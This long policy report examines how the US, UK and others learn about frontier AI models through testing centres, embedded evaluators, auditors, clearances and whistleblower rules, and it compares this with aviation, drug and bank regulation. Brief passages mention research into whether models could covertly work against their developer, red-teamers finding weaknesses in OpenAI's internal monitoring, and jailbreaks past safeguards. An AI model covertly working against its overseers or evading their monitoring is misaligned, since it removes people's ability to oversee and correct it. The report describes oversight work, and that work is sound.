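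The Associated Press described an informal version of this arrangement. Critics see it as a threat to the centre's independence, while supporters see it as a way to gain influence.

There is evidence for the supporters' view. According to Transformer, the centre seems to have tested both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 a few days before the government blocked them, but its results had little effect on the decision. Instead, the Treasury secretary, the president's chief of staff, a former AI adviser and several business leaders fought over what to do. Even a fully independent centre can produce findings that the government doesn't use.

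UK AISI is also close to political leaders, since its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. But it publishes much of its work, so outsiders can compare its findings with what ministers do. CAISI is now similarly close to political leaders but does not publish its work, so its staff would struggle to rebut an unfair accusation that they had softened a report.

A bill that the House science committee approved unanimously would give the centre a basis in law and $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million, though he withdrew an amendment to provide it. The bill would make the centre harder to close, but it wouldn't require developers to follow the centre's advice.

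### Secondments

Kratsios also told the committee that he wanted talented people to come for "tours of duty". One way to arrange this is a secondment, in which an employee works temporarily for another organisation and then returns.

A US law sets unusually detailed terms for exchanges between the Pentagon and private companies. Postings last from three months to two years and can be extended to a total of four years, and either side can end them at any time. A company employee posted to the Pentagon stays on the company's payroll but must obey the main federal conflict-of-interest laws, and may not see trade secrets or other private information that would be commercially valuable to the company. A Pentagon employee posted to a company must afterwards work for the government for twice as long as the posting lasted.

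The rule on trade secrets would cause problems at a testing centre. If CAISSI borrowed an Anthropic engineer on these terms, the engineer probably couldn't examine an unreleased OpenAI model, and could hardly be trusted to grade one of Anthropic's. The engineer might still teach the permanent staff how training works or help them design tests.

In a looser arrangement, the US Army made four technology executives part-time officers in its reserve in June 2025, including Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Andrew Bosworth of Meta, who kept their company jobs. The Army said it would keep them away from business involving their employers. Within days, the Pentagon announced a contract with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. Weil's appointment may not have affected the contract, but the timing is a reason the public might want to read the terms.

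US Tech Force, which the government launched that December, recruits technologists for two-year terms and lets partner companies, including OpenAI, nominate employees to work in government temporarily. The partners have agreed to consider recruits for jobs afterwards. This should attract applicants, but it also gives recruits a reason not to annoy a potential employer.

CAISI has also used outside expertise without bringing in outside staff. Under a research agreement, Scale AI built it a test of 600 questions about chemistry that could serve either harmless or dangerous purposes. FedScoop reported that the government picked the subject and Scale tried the questions on about 30 frontier models. Meta has owned 49% of Scale since 2025, so one AI developer has a large stake in a company that helps the government test all of them. CAISI can manage this conflict of interest by checking the questions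 and running the test itself, but it needs its own chemists to do that.

Public examples of officials working inside a frontier developer are hard to find. An agency could learn things from such a posting that a report would leave out, including which test results the company's own staff distrust. But an official who has spent a year at one developer may come to see its methods as normal and its rivals' methods as careless or fussy. An agency could reduce that risk by sending people to several developers and keeping each of them out of decisions about the developer that hosted them.

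### Clearances and classified channels

A security clearance is a government's decision, after a background check, that a person may see secrets up to a certain level. The person also needs a work-related reason to see any particular secret. A secure facility is a place where cleared people can discuss and store such material, and it usually bans phones and has protection against eavesdropping. A company needs approval for its own building before it can keep classified documents or run classified tests there.

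In March 2025 Anthropic asked the White House for faster security clearances and for classified channels between AI developers and the intelligence agencies. If an agency learns that foreign spies are trying to steal a model's weights, it may be unable to warn the engineers who guard them, because those engineers have no clearance. Clearance checks can take many months, while a developer may train and release a model in three.

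A developer needs the government's help to judge whether its model gives useful advice on building a nuclear weapon, because many of the correct answers are secret. From 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear arsenal, tested Anthropic's Claude in a top-secret environment. The agency's specialists could then judge whether Claude's answers were dangerous without telling Anthropic the correct ones.

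The agency later gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that could be shared outside that environment. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones, and tested it on several hundred artificial prompts. In August 2025 the company reported that the classifier had caught about 95% of the dangerous prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. It may do worse in practice because real conversations are messier than artificial prompts.

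Anthropic provided the model and the classifier in this exchange, with the government contributing its judgement and the warning signs. Officials learned what Claude could do in one narrow field, but little about Anthropic's next model.

The American testing centre has relied on other agencies for much of this work. When the Trump administration renamed the centre CAISI in 2025, it told CAISI to lead "unclassified evaluations" and to work with the defence and energy departments and the intelligence agencies, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. The agreements of May 2026 allowed testing in classified environments.

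The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which the Department of Homeland Security would lead. Banks and power companies already have such centres. When a member reports an attack, the centre warns the others, usually without naming the victim. An AI version would help a power company learn that attackers had started using a particular model. It would do less for officials who want to know about unreleased models, because the centres share information about threats, and a company would not think to report its own training plans as a threat.

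Secrecy makes findings hard to challenge. Anyone who read the 2024 report on o1 could object that luck might explain much of its lead over older models in the hacking test. If the test had been classified, most people would have heard only that the new model was better at hacking, or heard nothing. Secrecy can also hinder repairs, because an employee who learns of a weakness in a classified meeting may not be allowed to describe it to the uncleared colleague who could fix it. Officials can reduce these problems by asking a second cleared team to repeat the test and by writing an unclassified version of any finding that engineers need.

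### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers can also give inside access to people who don't work for the government. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September 2026 to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access" too.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving METR this kind of access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the main terms. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, though customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models are off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require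 narrow redactions. METR may publicly object to these without revealing what they cover.

These terms are much better than the ones METR had a few months earlier. METR (2026) disclosed that when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff for its public post. But a right to object to a redaction does not restore the missing text, such as the analysis of bottlenecks that Anthropic later withheld.

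Outside reviewers can also change what a company tells the public. In May, after reviewing part of Anthropic's February risk report, METR expected the company to revise the public version to reflect the review.

Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture raises more doubts. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, though it says the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter asking that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the developer, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture seems not to meet that condition, since it already had a business group dedicated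 to selling services based on Claude.

METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics including David Sacks still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The question is fair, but an evaluator with no ties to anyone in this small field might know very little about it.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run.
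- Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the evaluators will mainly check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety promises. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the ones outsiders know least about.

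Assessors have much less access than employees do. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

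Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give the company so much say over what it covers. That's true, but even a narrow assessment can find problems. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its models internally and found several new weaknesses.

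Evaluators are also short of people. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, although it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to CNBC (2026). After the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers had six days in total on site at OpenAI. They had so many records to read that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to follow.

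### The auditors promised under the Accord

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, which creates no legal duties, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia accepted four layers of control. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and set up an independent board committee to receive the reports.

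CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the White House and the companies set a timetable on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committees meet by then. A company could therefore hire its auditor a month before the standards for the audit are settled.

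| Inside observer | Who pays | Who can end the access | How findings reach the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR, from donations | Anthropic | Public reports, with redactions |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | No fixed route; narrower publication rights than METR |
| OpenAI's four assessors | METR pays its own way; terms for the others are unclear | OpenAI, and the first engagements are temporary | Mostly public reports, with limits |
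| Auditors under the Accord | Presumably the company that hires them | The company | No required route; they report to the company's board |

None of these arrangements requires an observer to tell the government anything. Officials may still hear a good deal from observers. For example, METR lists written testimony about the Hugging Face attack that its president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate on 30 September. But a company that dislikes an observer's findings can usually let the engagement lapse.

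Some legislators want to give the state more control over auditors. CNBC describes a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, under which the government would license independent verification organisations to test whether companies meet safety criteria. California's governor has signed one law that creates a framework for such organisations and another that sets up a state register of AI auditors. A licence would give an auditor a reason to care about its reputation with the state. But auditors may still hesitate to upset developers if the developers choose and pay them.

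### The OpenAI dismissals

Observers depend on employees who will tell them where to look. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking. Balesni said the company accused him of speaking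 too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of OpenAI's intellectual property. All three warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) prints OpenAI's account in full. OpenAI said a thorough investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the breach went beyond what their letter described, denied that it had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and promised to go ahead with outside assessors. It did not describe the breach, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private.

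The public evidence doesn't show who is right. The three may have shared something they shouldn't have, and a company has to be able to protect its secrets. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, its remaining staff know that colleagues who worked with METR lost their jobs, and they don't know exactly what those colleagues did wrong, so some will probably say less to assessors. OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing rules on what employees may tell an assessor and promising not to punish anyone who follows them.

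### Whistleblower protection

An employee can also go straight to the government, though OpenAI's exit agreements once threatened departing staff with the loss of their shares if they spoke out. In August 2024 Altman said that the company had removed those terms in May, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

California's SB 53 now bans frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a danger. It has four main conditions:

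- The employee's job must involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.
- The report must go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in a similar safety role who has the power to investigate or correct the problem.
- The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety.
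- If the report concerns a danger, the danger must come from a catastrophic risk, so the law's high threshold for casualties or damage applies here too.

Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

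The three OpenAI researchers might have trouble using these rules. METR is not on the list of protected recipients, so the law doesn't seem to cover what Korbak told it. The law seems more likely to cover his warnings to his own managers, but he would have to connect the loss of monitoring to a catastrophe on the scale the law describes. These provisions don't protect METR's staff inside Anthropic, because they are not Anthropic employees.

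The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan Senate bill introduced in May 2025, is broader. It would cover former employees and contractors as well as current staff, and would protect reports to Congress. An employee could report a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" without meeting a numerical threshold, and companies couldn't remove these rights by contract. But it too is designed for reports to the authorities or within the company, so it would do little for someone whose job is to talk to an outside evaluator. Legislators could fix this by protecting disclosures to evaluators who have agreed to keep trade secrets confidential. Employees could then use California's register of auditors to check which evaluators qualify.

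## How aviation, medicines and banking regulators check data supplied by industry

Most safety regulators depend on data from the companies they regulate. Aviation agencies don't design aircraft, and medicines agencies rarely run drug trials. AI officials who rely on developers' test results are in a similar position. Regulators in older industries have had decades to learn, often from failures, when they can trust such data. How well they judge it depends largely on what information they can demand, which tests or analyses they can repeat themselves, and how they can punish a company that misleads them.

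### Aviation

A new type of airliner can't carry passengers in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it. The manufacturer supplies the designs, safety analyses and test results, and its own employees do much of the checking. The FAA and the company agree on certification plans, which set out how the company will show that each system meets the safety rules. Company employees called authorized representatives then decide on the FAA's behalf whether the results are good enough. The FAA keeps some decisions, but it can hand over more of them as the project goes on.

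The manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best, and the FAA could hardly hire enough people to replace them. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight*, reported that the FAA's Boeing office had 47 staff, 25 of them engineers or technical project managers, while 1,500 Boeing employees acted for the agency, or 60 for each of the 25. These employees also depended on Boeing for their pay. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

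The best-documented failure is the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, flight-control software that pushes the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had added it because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled. Democratic congressional staff traced what the FAA knew about MCAS in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on about 600,000 pages of records:

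- In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, and no rule required it to.
- In June 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system. They feared that calling it new would bring more certification work and pilot training. An authorized representative agreed to the plan.
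- In March 2016, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful. The software could now move the horizontal stabilizer, the part of the tail that tilts the aircraft up or down, by 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6, and could do so at lower speeds. A few hours later, a Boeing pilot asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the flight manual. The official didn't know about the redesign and agreed.
- In December 2016 and January 2017, the FAA handed Boeing the approval of two safety analyses related to MCAS, which it had originally kept for itself. By then it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans.
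- In March 2017, the FAA certified the aircraft.

Boeing disputes part of this account. It told the committee that it had informed the FAA of the expanded design "on numerous occasions", and that FAA staff had seen it in flight tests. The committee accepts that some communications mentioned the change. But an international panel of aviation authorities found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans, and that information about MCAS had gone to separate groups within the FAA. Many of the facts had reached the agency but not the people making particular decisions. The same could easily happen with AI in the US government, where the testing centre, the NSA and CISA each receive different information from developers.

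Boeing had a strong financial reason to play MCAS down. It had agreed to cut Southwest Airlines' price by at least $1 million per MAX if the FAA required simulator training for pilots switching from the previous model. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement would have cost Boeing at least $200 million, or at least $391 million if Southwest exercised every option.

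The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. The FAA still did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. A company can therefore follow its reporting rules while the regulator lacks the information it most needs. Similarly, OpenAI probably had no duty to report the Hugging Face attack to California.

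Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including how a system works and might fail if it can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. It also protects whistleblowers at manufacturers and gives the FAA a say in which manufacturer employees may act on the agency's behalf. According to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*, the FAA said the act allows larger penalties for companies that put undue pressure on those employees.

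Boeing had earlier paid $1.21 million to settle two cases that both included allegations of such pressure, less than 1% of the smallest amount at stake in the Southwest contract. In January 2021 it agreed to pay over $2.5 billion to resolve a charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA, though most of that was compensation for airlines and only $243.6 million was a criminal fine.

The evidence on whether the reform worked is mixed. The act set up a panel to review Boeing's safety culture and its use of delegated powers, which produced the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report* in 2024. The panel thought that a reorganization at Boeing had reduced, but not eliminated, managers' opportunities to retaliate against authorized representatives. Later that year, the Department of Transportation OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying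 and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* found that those processes were not effective. That finding is about oversight of Boeing's production, so it doesn't directly test the new certification rules.

Repeating a company's test adds little if the company can influence the people taking it. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee, then chaired by a Republican, found that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the agency was recertifying the 737 MAX.

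### Medicines

Before a company can test an unapproved drug on people in the United States, it generally has to send its plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) describes how the company then registers every trial it intends to use in its application to sell the drug, and fixes in advance how it will collect and analyse the data. It must then report the results using those methods and hand over the raw data, which the FDA's statisticians reanalyse. FDA inspectors also visit some of the clinics that ran the trials and compare patients' records with the company's data.

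Fixing a trial's methods in advance matters because it stops a company from choosing its main measure after seeing the results. Suppose a company tests a useless drug on 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck. The chance that at least one looks like a success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and the company could then report that one as its main measure if its methods weren't fixed.

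Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants, which the agency approved between 1987 and 2004, with medical journal articles about them. The files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The effect size in the table is the drug's average advantage over a placebo, in standard deviations.

| | FDA's files | Medical journals |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 74 | 51 |
| Trials with a positive result | 38 (51%) | 48 (94%) |
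| Effect size | 0.31 | 0.41 |

Compared with the FDA's data, the journals overstated the effect of all 12 drugs, by about a third overall.

Part of the difference came from unpublished trials. Of the 38 trials that the FDA considered positive, 37 appeared in journals, but 22 of the other 36 did not. If the journals had described every published trial as the FDA did, 37 of the 51 (73%) would have appeared positive. The rest of the difference came from 11 trials that journals presented as positive although the FDA had not judged them positive. Nine of those articles omitted the result on the main measure chosen in advance, and the other two gave it less prominence than a better result.

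Turner and colleagues' study shows that the FDA was much better informed than a doctor who read the journals, because the FDA knew which trials existed. A doctor could have read all 51 articles and still not known that there were 23 more trials. The study could not determine whether companies had held back the missing trials or journals had rejected them. It also doesn't show that the drugs are useless, since the FDA's data still gave a positive average effect.

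But this information didn't reach most doctors. For the eight older drugs, Turner's team had to use paper copies of the FDA's reviews that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. A regulator can be well informed while the people who use the product are not, which is also a risk when AI companies report to governments in confidence.

A 2007 US law widened public registration of clinical trials and required companies to post many of the results on a government website, usually within a year of the trial's end. The law allowed fines of up to $10,000 a day, but the government had not yet fined anyone when DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked 4,209 trials for a 2020 paper in *The Lancet*. They found that only 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all.

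Reporting has still improved. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) found that journals had accurately reported all 15 positive trials of newer antidepressants and 7 of the 15 negative ones. In the earlier study, journals had accurately reported only 3 of the 36 trials that weren't positive. The law may explain some of the improvement, but many medical journals also started refusing unregistered trials in 2005.

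### Banking

Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders absorb losses before depositors do. Riskier loans require more capital. Under the international Basel II rules, which European banks began to use in 2007, a bank can use its own models to estimate the probability that a borrower will default within a year, if its supervisor approves the models. A formula turns that estimate into a capital requirement.

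Suppose a bank has lent €100 million to companies for an average of two and a half years. Each company has a 2% chance of default, and the bank would lose 45% of any loan that defaulted. Under the Basel formula, the bank must hold about €9.2 million of capital. If it understates the chance of default as 1%, it needs only €7.4 million, about a fifth less.

Supervisors inspect the models and compare their predictions with what happens. The comparison is easiest for trading. A bank reports a "value at risk", a loss that it expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. A year has about 250 trading days, so a bank with an accurate model should have two or three larger losses a year, known as breaches. Under the rules during the financial crisis of 2008, the basic capital requirement was the average value at risk multiplied by three, rising to four for a bank with ten or more breaches in a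 year.

Such a system is better at detecting understatement than at punishing it. If a bank's daily results followed a normal distribution and it reported half its true value at risk, it would have about 31 breaches a year, which its supervisor would almost certainly notice. But even with the highest multiplier, the bank would have to hold capital of only 4 × ½ = 2 times its true value at risk, while an honest bank would hold three times. Only a tougher response, such as making the bank replace the model, would remove the benefit.

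Two studies show that banks did understate their risks. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), by Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, used the German central bank's records of individual loans. German banks had moved their portfolios to the new rules in stages, so the researchers could compare loans whose capital requirement was set by the bank's own risk estimate with loans not yet treated that way. A 2016 version of the paper reported that loans in the first group defaulted at rates 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the banks had estimated. The same banks' estimates for the second group did not have this shortfall.

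If banks had understated risk only because they built their models in good years and did not foresee the financial crisis, both groups of loans should have been affected. Behn and colleagues also found that banks charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they had understated, which suggests that their loan officers knew about the risk. Officials can similarly compare what an AI developer reports with how it spends its money.

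In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017), Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng examined whether banks' reports of trading risk became less accurate after the banks lost capital. They used the values at risk and breaches that large banks in North America and Europe reported between 2002 and 2012. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had roughly one more breach in the following quarter. An accurate model should produce about 0.63 breaches per quarter.

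Market turmoil could cause both the loss of capital and the breaches, so the researchers also used a jump in the Basel multiplier, which changes how much a bank gains from understating its risk. The results again suggested that banks deliberately understated risk to save capital. The problem was worst when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when supervisors most need reliable reports.

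Regulators have since limited how much a bank can gain from its own models. Under the "output floor" agreed in 2017, a bank's models can't reduce its total risk figure below 72.5% of what a standard formula gives. If the standard formula implies €10 billion of capital and the bank's models imply €6 billion, the bank needs €7.25 billion. The European Union began phasing in the floor in 2025 and plans to reach the full level in 2030. However, the floor requires a bank whose loans really are safe to hold more capital than it needs, which gives it less reason to choose safe loans.

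Supervisors also run stress tests, which estimate how much banks would lose in a severe recession. In 2009 the US Federal Reserve tested the 19 largest American bank holding companies and found that ten together needed about $75 billion more capital. It now estimates losses with its own models, using detailed data that the banks supply. In the EU's main test, the banks do the calculations themselves under common assumptions, and supervisors challenge the results.

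For years the Federal Reserve kept many details of its stress-test models secret, partly so that banks couldn't arrange their portfolios to do well in the tests. Banks sued, arguing that the process was unfair, and in October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing the models and inviting comments on them. Developers and officials are having a similar argument over the White House's secret framework for reviewing AI models.

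### What made the data trustworthy

| | Aviation | Medicines | Banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the regulator know what evidence exists? | Not for MCAS, since Boeing had no duty to report the simulator test | Yes, for trials that support an application | Mostly, since every loan and trading day counts |
| Does it get the raw data? | It can ask, but company employees review much of it | Yes | Yes, in detail |
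| Does it repeat the work? | Some tests, which the company may influence | It reanalyses the data but rarely runs new trials | Yes, through its own stress tests |
| What can it do to the company? | Refuse to certify the aircraft, or fine the company | Refuse to approve the drug | Demand more capital, or ban the model |
| Who does the checking? | A small office overseeing 1,500 company employees | Its own statisticians and inspectors | Its own modellers and inspectors |

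The first row seems the most important, because regulators can't apply the other checks to evidence they don't know exists. If the FDA's statisticians had perfectly reanalysed only the published trials, they would still have overestimated how well antidepressants work. They needed to know the total number of trials as well as the number of successes. A register of tests is a practical way to deal with this common problem of selective disclosure.

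Fines seem to have mattered less than the power to refuse approval. The US government fined no one for late trial results for over a decade, but companies still sent the FDA their data because they couldn't sell their drugs otherwise. The power to refuse only works if the regulator knows what to ask for. The FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX, but its staff didn't know enough about MCAS to see a reason to refuse.

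### How far the comparison holds for AI

AI regulators lack agreed measures. Psychiatrists have standard, if imperfect, scales for depression, and a loan default is fairly easy to recognize, but officials have no comparable definition of a model that is dangerously good at hacking. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI, unlike medicine, lacked a rigorous science of evaluation. Without a standard measure, a developer has more freedom to choose a flattering one, so it is more important to fix the method in advance and hand over the raw results.

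A developer could do both for any test it uses to support a claim about safety. Before running the test, it would file the tasks, the number of attempts, the tools available to the model and the score that would count as dangerous. Afterwards, it would submit the full logs. Registering every quick experiment would be impractical, since engineers may run hundreds in a week. But if quick experiments are exempt, a company could try a test informally, dislike the result and never register it. This is harder for drug companies because they generally need the FDA's permission before giving anyone an unapproved drug. An AI regulator would probably have to check computing records to find unregistered tests.

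The speed of change is a harder problem. Boeing made its crucial change to MCAS a year before certification and the paperwork was still out of date by then, while an AI developer may change a model within a few weeks. The 737 MAX case supports Charnock and colleagues' proposal for a new report after every significant change, even if the product keeps its name.

Governments also have few frontier models of their own, which makes them less like the Federal Reserve and more like the FDA, which doesn't make its own drugs. The FDA relies on registration, raw data and people who can analyse them, and AI regulators could do the same. They could also repeat tests more easily, because a testing centre with access to a model can often do so in days, while repeating a drug trial may take years and expose patients to harm.

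It could also check safeguards much as banking supervisors check trading models. Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards stop 99% of attempts to misuse a model. If that were true, testers making 250 independent attempts should succeed two or three times, and they would succeed ten or more times in only about 0.03% of such tests. The comparison with banking is imperfect because attackers learn how to beat safeguards, whereas market movements aren't attempts to beat a bank's model. Once an attacker finds a method that works, the next hundred attempts may all succeed. The test would therefore be better at exposing a false claim than at confirming a true one.

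A regulator could also adapt the output floor to AI by requiring basic precautions for every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, however reassuring the developer's own test results are. The developer could still use its tests to argue for lighter rules, but only down to that minimum. Like the banking floor, this minimum would be stricter than necessary in some cases, because it would also apply to harmless models.

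The largest difference is that aircraft manufacturers and drug companies need legal permission to sell a new product, while American AI developers generally don't. Missing evidence delays an aircraft or a drug and costs its maker money, but an AI developer can usually release a model even if it withholds a test result. Officials can demand registration and raw data without requiring a licence, but companies would then have less reason to comply, and enforcement would depend more on fines. California's maximum fine of $1 million looks weak compared with what Boeing stood to lose on a single contract.

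A licence could delay the release of a good model, which could do harm if, for instance, defenders need it to fix security flaws, just as delays in approving a good drug harm patients. A regulator with too few experts might also hand the checking back to the developers, as the FAA did with Boeing. Fees from drug companies help the FDA avoid this by funding well over half of its work on human medicines. Critics worry that the fees make the agency too eager to please the industry, but a company that pays them can't choose its reviewer, unlike a developer that hires its own auditor.

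## What governments outside the United States can find out

Most governments have no frontier developer in their own country, so they learn about unreleased models from foreign companies, most of them American. In 2026 they also found out that the US government could stop those companies from sharing a model. Britain is the best-documented example. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to Alphabet, an American company.

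### How Britain got access

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, agreed to let governments test their next models before and after release. Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit* lists the EU and ten countries as parties, among them Britain, the US, Japan, Canada and Australia, but not India.

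The companies made the promise before anyone had settled how the tests would work. In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without letting the British institute test them first. Access improved that autumn, when the British and American institutes tested two models together. By October 2025, according to the law firm Burges Salmon, Anthropic and OpenAI were giving both institutes documents, non-public tools and details of their safeguards as well as the models.

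In return, the companies learned about safety gaps in their models. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes about 100 staff, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, who had found major gaps in every leading model they tested. The staff tell the developer about each problem, and the developer tries to fix it and reports back.

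This access proved useful in April 2026, when two ministers drew on UK AISI's own tests to warn British companies about Mythos Preview. They sent their letter on 15 April, about a week after Anthropic announced the model (Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats*). CISA still had no access to the model six days later, so the ministers had better evidence about it than CISA did. Other US agencies may have had access.

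UK AISI also tested Anthropic's next two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, before their release in June. In a debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a member of the House of Lords said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards, including one that could yield instructions for making dangerous substances. The speaker said Anthropic released the model anyway, and wanted the institute to have legal power to delay or block such launches. The minister didn't dispute the account but replied that the government had used the tests to advise companies and that existing regulators should handle the risks in their own sectors.

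### The American directive of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter ordering it to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national". The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. RUSI, a British defence think tank, quotes the letter in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Anthropic's account, as relayed in Fakti.bg's *UK Urgently Assesses Economic Impact of Potential Loss of Access*, agrees on the date, the models and the demand.

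Anthropic couldn't reliably separate foreigners from Americans, so it suspended the models for everyone. The government cited national security, and it disagreed with Anthropic about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. It is unclear whether UK AISI had already found that jailbreak.

On 27 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for trusted cyber defenders, while Fable 5 stayed restricted, according to *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (Constantin, 2026). The government lifted the remaining controls by July.

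Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the episode somewhat encouraging, according to Fakti.bg, because Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 from the whole market. A ban that also hurts American customers is hard to maintain. This is much less reassuring for a model that a company gives only to organisations it has vetted, because the company knows which customers are foreign and can easily exclude them. These restricted models are usually the ones that worry security officials most.

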